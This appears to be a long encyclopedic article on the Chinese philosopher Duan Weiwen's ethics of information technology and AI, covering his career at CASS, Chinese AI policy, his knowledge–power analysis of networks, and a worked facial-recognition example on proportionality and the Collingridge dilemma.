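# Duan Weiwen's philosophy of AI ethics

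## Duan Weiwen's career and the Chinese debate on AI ethics

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing. Duan's central idea is that the ethics of artificial intelligence concerns how technology reorganizes society and who governs that change. Faulty and misused programs are a problem, but on this view serious risks can also come from systems that work exactly as intended.

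In the abstract of *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, Duan (2025) writes that fields such as AI and the life sciences pose structural ethical risks because they transform the "sociotechnical system". He describes ethical norms as provisional working assumptions that the groups concerned keep updating. If he is right, it matters a good deal who takes part in the updating.

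A sociotechnical system consists of technologies together with the people, institutions and rules through which they work. In 2019, for example, a citizen sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won, as the German research institute MERICS recounts in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021). The system in this case includes the camera, the park's power to require a scan for entry, whoever stores the data afterwards, and the law under which a visitor can object. Even a perfectly accurate camera would leave the other parts unchanged. Scholars outside China also take a sociotechnical approach. Watson, Moekander and Floridi (2025), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, defend what they call sociotechnical pragmatism as a basis for feasible, effective and proportionate governance, and Duan's abstract also ends with the principle of proportionality.

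### Training, books and posts

Duan took a first degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's degree and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Weiwen Duan*. In China, that discipline developed under the name "dialectics of nature", a Marxist study of science that goes back to Friedrich Engels, and some of its journals still use the name. In *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, a history of the philosophy of technology in China, Liu Baojie divides seventy years into five stages: a prehistory, a period of translation, the founding of an academic discipline, dialogue with foreign scholars, and recent attempts at a philosophy of technology with Chinese characteristics.

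Duan's first two books were *Truss up Time: Technology and Life World* (2001) and *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (2002). *Acceptable Science* (2014) is about the foundations of contemporary science, and *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (2020) deals with a society that organizes its production, knowledge and daily life through information technology. Duan's early chapter *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* (2008) discusses the knowledge–power structure, in which those who control knowledge and technology also shape how others act. This idea goes back to the French philosopher Michel Foucault.

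From 2017 to 2022 Duan was chief researcher of a project on the "intelligence revolution" and technology's growing hold on human beings. The National Social ScienceUnd, China's largest public fund for social research, supported it as a major project. In 2020–2021 Duan studied the ethics of facial recognition as a fellow of the Berggruen China Center, which Peking University and the Berggruen Institute had set up in 2018.

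The same profile lists him on the editorial board of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. Responsible innovation is the practice of anticipating a technology's effects and involving the people it will affect while its design can still change. In Hangzhou, this would have meant asking visitors about face scans before the park bought the equipment. The practice is difficult because a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, when its design is easy to change. By the time the effects are clear, money and habit have usually fixed the design. MERICS reports that Duan often argues that innovation moves faster than ethics, so ethicists should work on the risks of particular applications and spend less effort on abstract prescriptions. He also wants the public to take part in oversight.

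Duan's current posts are not entirely clear. The Berggruen profile, from the time of his fellowship, lists him as director of both the department of philosophy of science and technology at the CASS Institute of Philosophy and the academy's Research Center for Science, Technology and Society, and as a distinguished professor at the academy's university. China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022) still used the research-center title. The byline of his 2024 article on artificial general intelligence, *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建*, lists the university and the Institute of Philosophy.

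The most recent record of Duan dates from July 2026, when the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), a study of superintelligence. CGAIG's announcement lists him among nine expert advisers, giving his affiliation as CASS but no title. He was therefore still at the academy in mid-2026, but neither directorship is confirmed after 2022. A separate team of twelve wrote the study, so its main proposal, that humans make ethical contracts with intelligent robots, should not be attributed to Duan.

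### A scholar at a state academy

CASS was formed in May 1977 from a department of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's academy for the natural sciences. It answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. South-South Galaxy, a platform for cooperation among developing countries, counts 41 research institutes at CASS and describes it as both the leading academic institution for philosophy and social science and a high-end national think tank. CASS scholars therefore do academic research inside an organization that also advises the government.

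Some CASS authors write very close to the official line, but not all of them should be read that way. The American think tank CSIS, in its *Original Source* note on the academy, introduces an article in which a deputy director of one CASS institute ties a Chinese diplomatic initiative directly to Xi Jinping's doctrine of national security. MERICS, which strongly criticizes Beijing's use of AI for surveillance, found in 2021 that the party-state oversees the debate on AI ethics and sets strict limits to it. Companies, universities and citizens do argue within those limits, and MERICS warned against treating all academic work as an instrument of the state. It counted Duan among China's most prominent thinkers on the social questions around AI and big data.

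Some scholars have a more formal role in policy, through seats on government committees. Sun Chunchen, a researcher at the same Institute of Philosophy as Duan, is a member of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, according to AI-HSS (2025), an institute at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China that hosted a lecture by Sun. Two scholars from outside CASS, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the science ministry's committee on AI governance when MERICS wrote. MERICS credits Duan with research and public argument but does not mention him holding a committee seat. It considered it an open question how far even the committee members could influence government policy or corporate practice.

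The academy has also had to regulate itself. In July 2026 it opened an academic ethics review committee and issued trial norms for the use of AI in research, according to TMTPost's *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026). On November 8 it held a symposium on academic ethics in the age of AI, according to *Economic Daily*'s *“人工智能时代的学术伦理”研讨会举办* (2026).

### Chinese policy since 2017

The State Council made AI ethics a matter of national policy in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017. The plan called for an initial system of laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. It also urged codes of conduct for designers of AI products and an ethical framework for collaboration between humans and machines. The plan also made AI a means of modernizing "social governance", which included using it to grasp the psychology of groups.

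On June 17, 2019, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for "responsible AI". DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated them into English in *Translation* (2019). They are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Under shared responsibility, the committee wanted the duties of developers, users and beneficiaries spelled out. Under agile governance, it wanted the principles to cover a product's whole life cycle. It also wanted research to anticipate the risks of more advanced AI, a demand close to responsible innovation.

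How much the principles bind anyone is uncertain. MERICS cautioned that the phrase "human rights" in them implies no endorsement of liberal values, and that "human–machine harmony" may prepare the public for more monitoring. China's data protection rules are stronger evidence than this wording. As MERICS described them in 2021, they restricted what companies may collect but left the government almost free to use citizens' data for public security. The government is also a major customer of the firms it regulates, and both roles matter to Duan's question of who governs technological change.

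On March 20, 2022, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council jointly issued opinions on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology. Philosophers responded quickly. Branches of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature co-hosted a first forum on March 31 and held further meetings in May, July and September. The journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* printed a selection of the papers that November.

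One of those papers shows that the official document prompted the discussion without dictating all of its content. In *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神*, Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu (2022) blame the harms of technology on the pursuit of novelty, the profit motive and rivalry between states. They argue that capital and technology have fused, so a change in ownership alone would no longer end these harms. They also write that organs of political power use technology to tighten control over what people do and think, though they name no country. Their remedy draws on classical Chinese thought about humanity's place in nature, and they close by praising the Party's leadership.

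China still had no general AI law in 2026, and its rules were spread over several instruments. Interim measures of 2023 govern generative AI services such as chatbots, and trial measures for the ethics review of science and technology followed. Another set of measures deals specifically with AI ethics. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), published in *Xinmin Evening News*, explains two articles of the AI ethics measures. Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and those with the means should set up a committee with experts in technology, ethics and law. Under Article 15, reviewers look at fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications, and developers must keep logs so that investigators can trace a failure to a particular stage and person. It is uncertain whether these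 measures have taken effect.

An ethics committee can also exist mainly on paper. The facial recognition company Megvii was one of the few Chinese firms to create one early, but an international expert it listed as a member told MERICS that they had never joined.

The newest document is a softer one, the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, which the national standards committee for cybersecurity issued in May 2026. This technical guideline gives priority to human-centered development and human leadership over AI, as Jiang and Shi (2026) report in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*. A law may follow, since the government has stepped up its research on AI legislation and intends to start drafting. The essay *中國人工智能立法* (2026), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns against building the law around a list of risks, because such a list treats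 AI as uniform and ignores differences between stages, capabilities and settings. Duan's preference for work on particular applications is consistent with this argument.

### Alignment, tools and the public

Much technical work on AI safety aims at value alignment, which means making AI systems behave in accordance with human values. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. This method leaves open whose preferences count, and it deals with one system at a time. Even a chatbot that always gave the preferred answers could change how schools teach or firms hire once millions of people used it. Duan's structural risks arise at the level of society, where such changes occur.

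Chinese authors disagree about what kind of thing they are trying to align. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (June 2026), a discussion in the Party theory journal *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei calls AI a new production tool. Yang argues that because AI has no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility of its own, its purpose is to free people from dull and dangerous work. Sun Kaiqi (2026) rejects this one-way view of the relationship and wants governance to rest on a balance between two subjects, human and AI. The difference matters in practice because only people can be responsible on Yang's account, while Sun has to explain what an artificial subject could answer for.

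National leaders have also set the terms of discussion. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, they posed four questions: how people should live with machines that think, how to keep algorithmic decisions safe, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how to spread the benefits as gaps widen. Chen Fan, a philosopher of technology at Northeastern University in Shenyang, answered them in a lecture with a phrase from Marx, the free and all-round development of human beings. *Shanghai Observer* covered the lecture in *提出AI的时代之问，陈凡：最终指向人的全面自由发展* (2026).

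Chinese research on AI ethics is often abstract, and this has been slow to change. MERICS found in 2021 that most of it stopped at concepts and proposed norms, with little critical work on specific applications. Wang Shuo (2026), a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University, still wrote of the "identity dilemmas" of science and technology ethics as a discipline and called for more empirical studies.

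Li Xia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University comes closer to Duan's demand for public participation. In a *People's Daily* article, which also ran as China Military Online's *AI时代，公众的参与度越高，越有可能引导技术向善* (2026), Li argues for "distributed" ethical governance, in which everyone from designer to consumer has a duty of oversight. Users notice problems that developers never thought of, and their involvement can check the largest firms' pursuit of profit. Li grants that the older model, which holds designers and producers responsible, makes it clear whom to blame, though it fails with complex products. It is not obvious how blame would stay clear when so many people share oversight.

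## Information technology, power and the self

Public oversight of technology works only if the public has some power over it. In his 2008 chapter on the knowledge–power structure, written for a volume on applied ethics, Duan examined how much power ordinary users have. His examples are online games, virtual communities and the commercial internet of the time. Chinese scholars who now write about algorithms often describe the same problems, though the chapter never uses the word "algorithm".

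### Three dimensions of information space

Duan uses "information space" for the space-like settings that information and communication technologies create, such as cyberspace. These settings are not physical places, so "space" is a metaphor, and he thinks it matters which idea of space people have in mind. In the mechanistic picture, which he traces to Descartes and Kant, space is a geometric container, and whatever lies inside is an object that someone outside can grasp and control. Existentialist philosophers started instead from people who already live in a world and care about things in it. Duan draws his dimension of objects from the mechanistic picture, and those of intentions and interaction from the existentialist one.

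Duan takes his account of objects from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that modern technology makes everything appear as stock waiting for use. A river becomes a supply of water power, and people become a supply of labour. According to Duan, this happens through data in information space. Systems extract information from anything they can register and make it computable, so that their operators can process events in advance and control them in real time. Knowledge is also separated from the people who produced it and circulates as a resource that others can trade.

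"Intention" here has its philosophical sense of the mind being directed at something. For Heidegger, nearness in lived space depends more on concern than on physical distance, so a friend's message can be nearer to someone than the table under the phone. Duan restates this in terms of attention, so that things are near when people attend to them and far when they ignore them. People constantly look for information that suits their interests and put out information for others to find. This exchange creates information space and spreads it into daily life.

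People are also in information space together. Duan takes this third dimension from Heidegger's idea of being with others and from Edmund Husserl's "intersubjectivity", the existence of a shared world that is valid for several people at once. Duan argues that users do not arrange this shared space on their own terms, because a "worldmaking power" legally reshapes what they attend to and how they meet. For instance, the members of an online forum talk to each other, but its owner decides which posts everyone sees first.

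A reader who rejects Heidegger's view of technology can still follow the rest of the chapter. The argument about power depends on only two claims from this part: digital systems turn activity into data, and other people can direct a person's attention.

### The two spirals

Foucault illustrated the link between knowledge and power with the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching and begin to police themselves. He thought modern knowledge works similarly, through many small techniques of discipline that everyone both applies and undergoes. Customers and drivers who rate each other are one example. Duan finds the same indirect social control throughout information space.

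To find out who benefits, Duan borrows a method from the sociology of technology and follows everyone with a stake in building the system. He lists users, access providers, content companies, non-profit information services, hardware and software makers, industry managers, government departments and the state. Those with the most knowledge and power dominate the rest, and two feedback loops then strengthen their lead.

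Duan describes two feedback loops. In the technology spiral, new information technology makes people want more of it, which speeds up development and entrenches the companies that supply it. The market spiral starts once a network has enough users. Each new user then makes the network more valuable to everyone already on it and puts people outside it at a greater disadvantage.

He relies on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about the value of networks, to explain the market spiral. In a network of *n* people, each person can reach *n* − 1 others, so the total value is proportional to *n*(*n* − 1), or roughly *n*². When a network grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people, *n*(*n* − 1) rises from 999,000 to 3,998,000. Doubling the users therefore roughly quadruples the total value, while the number of people each user can reach about doubles.

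Under the law, users also benefit from gathering in one place. Two separate networks of 1,000 people are worth about 2 million together, while one network of 2,000 is worth about 4 million. A newcomer gets twice as much from joining the network of 2,000 as from joining one of 1,000, so the larger network grows further.

But none of this determines who is in charge. The formula counts every user equally, so a member-owned cooperative would have the same value as a company of equal size with a single owner. If anything, the law seems to favour ordinary users, since they make up nearly all of *n*. Duan sees this and adds the premise that the market spiral operates on top of the technology spiral. The technology's suppliers are already ahead when users arrive, and the users then add value to a system that the suppliers control.

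The whole argument about domination depends on this premise, which Duan asserts without much defence. E-mail is a difficult case for him because its standards are open and anyone may run a server, so the network could become enormous without any one company owning it. A lead lasts only if the leader controls something that users cannot take with them or that rivals cannot copy.

*平台制度体系中私权嵌入的惯性及其合法性辨析* (2026), an article on platforms as institutions by Chen Long and Chen Ze of Soochow University, fills part of this gap. It describes three kinds of lock-in: network effects keep users on the platform, data barriers protect it on the supply side, and opaque systems make its governance inaccessible. These additions make Duan's premise plausible for the large platforms, but it remains weak for technologies with open standards.

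Dominant firms also directly influence what users want. In an "attention economy", Duan argues, the culture industry earns most by exploiting desire, the strongest form of intention. It reduces feelings to desires, then sells an endless supply of new desires in place of the feelings. A few groups turn other people's attention into wealth, while people absorbed in entertainment have less attention left to ask whether the powers over them are legitimate and fair.

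### Harms to users

Duan groups the harms under two old philosophical terms. Alienation is the separation of a thing from what it essentially is, and he admits that the concept is idealist. "Falling" is Heidegger's word for how people become alienated. Having to choose one's own life causes an anxiety with no definite object, and many people escape it by doing what "one" does. They settle into idle talk, restless curiosity and a vagueness in which nothing is decided. Falling can also take the form of addiction, in which the whole world looks like a set of wishes to satisfy.

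Two of the harms concern the distribution of information. The digital divide separates the information-rich from the information-poor. Duan treats it as a mechanism that produces and reproduces social classes, which implies that handing out computers would not be enough to close it. Information barriers are compulsory limits on what people can find and publish. The existing power structure is a pyramid that information space could flatten, so the two are bound to conflict.

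He grants that filtering information, or even watching users as in a panopticon, can help to keep information secure. He has three reservations:

- Barriers may also stop neutral information and hold back new ways of producing knowledge.
- Because so many interests are entangled, filtering generally leaves corrosive entertainment alone.
- The consumers of information end up paying for the barriers.

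The point about entertainment is the most damaging of these because, if filters exist to protect people, they miss the content that Duan considers most harmful. He doesn't say who operates the filters, though in China the obvious operator is the state.

The remaining harms affect the self. Duan writes that when people present themselves on a screen, they imagine being someone else and look at themselves through that person's eyes. He suspects that this imagined viewer mostly reflects the unconscious fantasies of a group, such as a subculture, and is seldom a real other person. Users can try out several selves and possible lives this way, but they risk ending up with a fragmented self.

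People can also lose their sense of what is real. The French theorist Jean Baudrillard used "hyperreality" for simulations that seem more real than what they simulate, and Duan applies the idea to virtual environments. His clearest example is time. In an online game, players lose the physical cues that show the time of day and have only the game's own calendar. Absorbed players feel that little time has passed or forget about time altogether, and this is often how compulsive use begins.

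Duan compares compulsive use with drug use. He says that a psychoactive drug acts on the chemistry of the nerves, while an online game acts on intentions, through temptations that its makers build into the design and that users can hardly resist. The chapter gives a possible mechanism for compulsive use but no data on how common it is. Duan's claims about the digital divide and the barriers do not depend on this psychology, so they could hold even if most players are perfectly well.

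### Rights, communities and self-discipline

Duan's remedy begins with information rights, which include access to information, the freedom to publish it, privacy, security, intellectual property and the preservation of cultural diversity. Duan regards these as, at a minimum, negative rights, which forbid others to interfere. In Duan's view, the rights come with responsibility for what people do online, and anyone judging that conduct should consider its short-term and long-term effects both in information space and outside it.

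He goes further with a principle he calls justice in the information ecology, modelled on environmental justice. He argues that information space has become an artificial environment people cannot do without, so they now need to have and use information to survive. The basic information rights should therefore count as human rights, and some of them, above all access, should become positive rights, which oblige someone to provide what people are entitled to. For example, a negative right to information forbids officials to cut off a village's connection, while a positive right would require someone to build one.

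Duan says that information rights result from compromise among the owners, providers, users and managers of information. But if some of these parties dominate the others, as he has just argued, the compromise will favour the dominant parties. The principle of justice in the information ecology helps because it is based on need and sets a minimum that the compromise must respect. However, Duan does not say in the chapter who must pay for a positive right or enforce it, or give a rule for cases where the right of access conflicts with intellectual property.

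Duan argues that online communities should make their own rules. He describes a cycle in which members start with a rough consensus and a first set of rules, encounter a conflict the rules do not cover, discuss it and agree on new rules. This can work only if a community has established ways to discuss ethical questions and give guidance. The provisional norms in his 2025 abstract apply a similar idea to a whole society.

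People also face the screen alone, so Duan makes an ethics of the self the foundation. He compares it to Foucault's "technologies of the self", practices by which people work on their own conduct. Users should reflect on their habits, manage their time online and bring their virtual and real selves together. They may seek fulfilment and pleasure as long as they do not hinder other people's legitimate pursuit of the same things, in intention or in effect, and their present enjoyment does not reduce their future ability to develop and be happy. The second condition would allow a long evening of gaming, but not a habit that leaves the player unable to enjoy anything else.

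Duan presents the whole programme as "life politics", the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's term for politics concerned with how to live. Grassroots power is meant to restrain the hierarchy, and self-discipline to protect individuals from manipulation.

### Whether users can restrain the structure

Duan does not expect the internet to free people by itself. He notes that information space never became the independent realm that John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had predicted. Still, he sees gains in the disclosure of information, public comment, consumer protection and criticism of academic work. He also cites the World Bank's four conditions for empowering people: access to information, inclusion and participation, accountability, and the capacity to organize locally.

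The capacity to organize is probably the most important of the four, because users have little power over a network unless they can leave it together. Someone who leaves a network of 1,000 people alone loses 999 connections, while everyone who stays loses only one, so a lone protest hurts the protester far more than the network. If 500 people leave together, the network keeps half its users but, by Metcalfe's law, only about a quarter of its value (249,500 instead of 999,000).

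Coordination is harder when the platform's owner controls the place where users would have to organize. Chen and Chen point out that platforms enforce their rules directly through code, which excludes governments and the public from making them. A community on such a platform could complete Duan's whole cycle of discussion and still find that the software blocks its new rule. Chen and Chen want the public to move between platforms like nomads and to reverse-engineer their systems. They also hope that the spread of Chinese platforms abroad will break up existing monopolies. That competition would give users more platforms to choose from, but each would still have an owner.

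Self-discipline is the weaker half of the remedy. It makes little sense to rely on users to resist a design that, as Duan says, they can hardly resist. His principle of responsibility takes long-term effects into account, so it could extend to the people who design addictive games, but he does not apply it to them. Self-management may well help an individual user, but it does not change the design or the profits from it, so the next user faces the same temptation.

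### Algorithmic power

Duan returned to the ethics of information technology in his 2020 book, *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization*. The title now refers to a whole civilization rather than a space, but it doesn't show whether he kept the two spirals or still made self-discipline the foundation, so the arguments above are best dated to 2008. His subjects have changed since then. The Berggruen Institute's profile lists big data and AI as his recent focus, and in March 2024 the journal *智能社会研究* opened an issue with his article on the ethical governance of large AI models in finance.

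Other Chinese scholars have developed the idea of algorithmic power (算法权力), which resembles the knowledge–power structure. In *算法权力在管理领域的研究回顾、探索与展望*, a review of management research, Bao Yan and colleagues (2024) define it as the control and influence that algorithms have over people's behaviour. It involves supervising how people work, setting norms for their conduct and guiding their thinking. The review describes three mechanisms: embedding, iteration and discipline, the last of which is Foucault's theme. Bao and colleagues also say that algorithmic power can help companies and workers create value together and can make workers happier and feel more secure, benefits that have no counterpart in Duan's chapter.

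In *Knowledge Power in the Algorithmic Age*, Cao Wei of Southeast University identifies a new kind of knowledge power within science. Cao argues that researchers who use AI come to depend on large cloud platforms whose workings they cannot inspect and whose interfaces they cannot easily stop using. Cao also argues that large technology companies restrict access to open knowledge and sell it back as a paid service. Duan had described knowledge becoming separated from its makers and turning into a resource. In Cao's account, those makers are scientists, who then have to pay for access to it.

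Duan's reliance on self-ethics also has a recent parallel. In *Beyond "Reverse Adaptation"*, Li Lun and Liu Mengdi (2025) of Dalian University of Technology describe people who adapt themselves to algorithms without noticing and lose touch with what they originally wanted. Li and Liu propose an ethical attitude in which people examine this adaptation and aim at a good life in harmony with others. The difficulty is the same as in 2008, and perhaps greater, because people must notice an adaptation before they can examine it.

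Others put more weight on institutions. *Unveiling Algorithmic Power and Its Abstract Domination in the Digital Intelligence Era* (2025) traces the power of algorithms to capital and, like Duan, connects that power with hyperreality and alienation. The article distinguishes people who identify with the system unconsciously, people who make a rational compromise with it, and people who resist. This usefully corrects Duan's picture of falling, since a person may understand how an app works and still use it because the alternatives are worse. Better self-knowledge would not change that person's behaviour. The article therefore calls for limits on capital's control of algorithms, through both ethical norms and institutional constraints.

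The legal scholar Chen Canqi (2023) is more specific in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制*, an article on platforms that abuse algorithmic power through discrimination, malicious account bans and misuse of data. Chen proposes new rights for individuals, special duties for "gatekeeper" platforms and stricter antitrust enforcement. These measures supply much of what Duan's chapter lacks, because someone has to enforce the rights, the duties fall on the stronger party, and an antitrust authority can act without waiting for thousands of users to coordinate.

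Chen's measures are all aimed at platforms, but Duan also counts government departments and the state among those who build information space. China's data rules already had this gap when MERICS examined them in 2021, so stronger regulation of platforms could move power from companies to the government without giving users any more. Duan's demand for rights based on human need would apply to both companies and the government, but in 2008 he did not say who could enforce those rights against a state.

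## Deep technologization and responsible innovation

Rights can stop abuses that lawmakers already know about, but new technology keeps changing what companies and governments can do. Duan's later work is about this change. He calls it deep technologization (深度科技化), the process by which science and technology reshape society and human beings.

### What the term means

The term appears in the Chinese title of Duan's research project on the "intelligence revolution". The Berggruen Institute translates it as "Deepening Techno-scientific of Human Being" in its profile and as "Deepening Techno-Scientific Nature of Human Beings" in its notice for a 2021 bookshop event, *Is Technology a "Smart" Drug?* The keywords of Duan's 2025 paper in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China* include "deep technological application", which is probably the same term. Yao Bingyang, Wang Huihui and Chen Qingjiang use "deep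 technologization" in *深度科技化时代医学科技伦理治理路径探究* (2025), an article on medical ethics.

Wang explains in *Reflecting on Chinese Artificial Intelligence and National Responsible Innovation* that the word 科技 joins science and technology in a single concept. English has no everyday equivalent, which is part of the trouble with translating the title. "Application" is the most misleading translation because it suggests that people merely use finished tools more often, whereas in the Chinese title humanity itself becomes technologized.

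Duan does not define deep technologization in the project title or in the 2025 abstract, so its meaning has to be inferred from what he says about changes in society and in human beings. His 2025 account of the sociotechnical system deals with society. In the abstract of his 2024 article on artificial general intelligence, which deals with human beings, he calls generative AI a mirror of human intelligence and a synthetic intelligence built on human data. He would rather ask how human intelligence can become more adaptable than dwell on whether AI will harm people, so deep technologization does not mean only a loss.

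Other authors use the term more loosely. Yao and colleagues apply it to the present era, in which Chinese medical research is moving from following other countries to leading them. This use of the term could fit any period of fast innovation.

Deep technologization differs from ordinary spread, which can be measured by counting users, because it also changes the position of people who never use the technology. Peter Hershock of the East-West Center drew a similar distinction at a forum in Hangzhou where Duan also spoke, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*. He said that people have "exit rights" from tools, because anyone can decline to use them, but technologies are environments in which everyone takes part. A person can refuse to own a gun and still live in a society that weapons have changed. Likewise, a patient without a smartphone is worse off once the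 local clinic takes bookings only through an app.

Cars and writing also met this test long ago, so deep technologization can't by itself show that AI is a special case. It does imply that regulators should also consider people who neither bought a product nor agreed to use it.

### Risk in the sociotechnical system

Duan's three-step argument in the 2025 abstract begins with the structure of the sociotechnical system. If a technology changes who depends on whom, or who can observe and decide, some of its risks come from the new arrangement, and inspecting the device alone will not reveal them.

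Many assessments start from a list of harms instead. In *前沿科技的伦理风险*, Lu Xiao, Liu Huihui and colleagues (2024) sort the risks of frontier technology into seven kinds: safety, life, privacy, environment, morality, disaster, and the combination of several technologies. They also count the restructuring of society, which interests Duan, among the general features of such risks. A list is easier to use in an ethics review because a committee can go through it item by item. But a single change in who holds power may appear under several headings, or look too small under each to cause concern.

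The second step concerns how people know these risks. Duan counts both risk perception and ethical norms among the relevant groups' provisional working assumptions, which people act on before they are certain of them, and calls both collective cognition. For example, a hospital might start by requiring a doctor to confirm every AI diagnosis, then revise the rule after seeing which diagnoses doctors correct. On this view, the original rule was a reasonable starting point even if it turns out to be wrong.

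Finally, Duan describes risk perception as systemic and malleable, and says that it "both shapes and enlarges the space for innovation". Presumably, people who see a technology as uniformly dangerous will want to ban it, while those who distinguish between its uses may accept some of them under conditions, which lets regulators permit more. But malleable perception can also change in the other direction. People who learned how much a harmless-looking device records might want less of it, a possibility Duan does not mention in the paper's abstract.

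### A face scanner at the entrance

During his Berggruen fellowship, Duan planned to lead the drafting of a comprehensive report on facial recognition, drawing on other societies' attitudes and on China's own culture and philosophy. The institute's profile describes the plan but includes no findings. The following case is therefore an illustration, although several of its ideas come from Duan's talk on the "gaze of data" at the Hangzhou forum.

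Suppose 1,000 people work in an office building, and each enters and leaves once a day, 250 days a year. That makes 500,000 passages a year. If the scanner fails to recognize someone once in every 1,000 passages, it makes 500 mistakes a year. A better model that fails once in every 100,000 makes five, and an engineer could fairly call the problem nearly solved.

The scanner also produces 500,000 records a year of who was where and when. The guard who used to let people in forgot most of this by evening. The employer can now look up who arrives late, which colleagues leave together and who has stopped coming in on Fridays, while workers can't look up the same things about the employer. Making the scanner more accurate doesn't reduce this imbalance, and it makes the records more useful to whoever holds them.

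An ordinary key card also leaves a log, so part of the change came before facial recognition. But a card registers only where its holder presents it, and the holder can leave it at home. A facial scanner makes it possible to watch people without any action on their part, because any suitable camera can capture a face, including the face of a visitor who never agreed to anything.

Duan's talk helps explain why a bare list of times matters. He said that people worry about their calls and chats being exposed, while much of the insight comes from metadata such as the time, length and place of a call. An entry log is this kind of metadata. He also said that not everyone has the right to gaze at and measure others, and that most people have little idea how power works through data. If the employer used the log to decide promotions, that would be what he called "possibility management", in which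 earlier data determine people's present and future opportunities.

Faults and structural changes can also combine. Duan called data a new "skin" and the unfavourable traces on it "data scars", which people cannot remove. Suppose the scanner wrongly rejects a worker and records a suspicious attempt to enter. An engineer may fix the model the next week, but the record stays in the file, and a manager may read it years later. The faulty match has then become part of how the organization sees that worker.

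A rule about faces alone would not go far enough. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) points out that other biometric technologies carry very similar risks. If a city banned face scans at building entrances, a building could switch to another biometric system and keep the same log.

### The five proposals

Duan ends the 2025 abstract with five strategies for reducing risk in advance. He states each in a phrase, so the applications to the building are again illustrations.

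The first is to define ethical boundaries for scientific inquiry. These boundaries apply before a product exists, for instance to a project that tries to infer people's political loyalty from their faces. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, told the Hangzhou forum that AI research is usually value-neutral, a view that leaves less reason for such boundaries.

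Duan's second proposal is to set appropriate ethical and legal thresholds, presumably the points at which stricter duties begin. For example, a building's operator might be free to keep entry records for a day but need an outside review to keep them for a month. At the forum, the legal scholar Xu Ke described comparable limits in China's Personal Information Protection Law. Profiling must be no more detailed than necessary, and people should be able to refuse an automated decision or ask for a human to intervene.

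Open and comprehensive governance depends on who takes part. The landlord and the vendor will be involved anyway, but governance should also include the office workers, cleaners and regular visitors who have to live with the scanner. A cleaner who arrives alone at five in the morning may notice problems that nobody else does.

Duan also wants better public literacy in the ethics of science and technology. Workers in the building who understand the difference between a false match and an entry log can ask about both. Without that knowledge, they might ask about surveillance and accept a lower error rate as an answer.

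The last proposal is the principle of proportionality. In law, this usually means that a measure must serve a legitimate purpose, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefit must justify the burden. A face scanner might pass this test at the door of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, but it would probably fail at the door of the canteen, where a card is enough. The principle also limits regulators, since a ban on all scanners would be excessive if requiring the records to be deleted gave the same protection. Duan does not indicate whether he wants the principle to protect workers from intrusive technology or innovators from excessive regulation.

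### The Collingridge dilemma

All five strategies are supposed to work in advance, so they face the same difficulty as responsible innovation: a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and hard to change late. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. The building's owner could have picked a different system before signing the contract, but five years later the guards have gone, the payroll software gets working hours from the gate, and the insurer expects the records.

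*Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in China Based on Responsible Innovation* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2019) applies the dilemma to AI. If governments control AI too strictly at the start, they may hold back a technology that could help reduce poverty and disease, but if they wait until it matures, control may cost too much.

Duan's talk used a related idea from the American sociologist William Ogburn, "culture lag", which holds that material culture changes faster than the laws, ethics and beliefs that regulate it. Duan's examples were the data that self-driving cars must collect about roads and passengers, which existing law was far from ready for, and the death of a passenger who jumped from a ride-hailing vehicle because she did not trust the driver. He wanted philosophers to ask how to reduce harm before technology, law and ethics settle into a new normal.

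Faster legislation would fix a lag in the law, but it would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still be acting without the necessary knowledge.

Responsible innovation aims to help people know more at the early stage and correct a technology more easily at the late stage. Chen and colleagues take four activities from the British scholar Richard Owen: prediction, reflection, consultation and feedback. The building's owner would imagine how a manager might use the log, ask whether the scanner is needed at all, consult the people who pass the door, and then change the plan in response. A trial at one entrance would show the owner some of the scanner's effects, and keeping the old card readers would make it possible to switch back.

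Such a precaution can make sense even when nobody can say what will go wrong. Suppose it costs 10,000 yuan to keep the card readers working during the trial and 200,000 yuan to replace them later. Keeping them is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them again exceeds 10,000/200,000, or 5%. The owner only has to estimate that chance.

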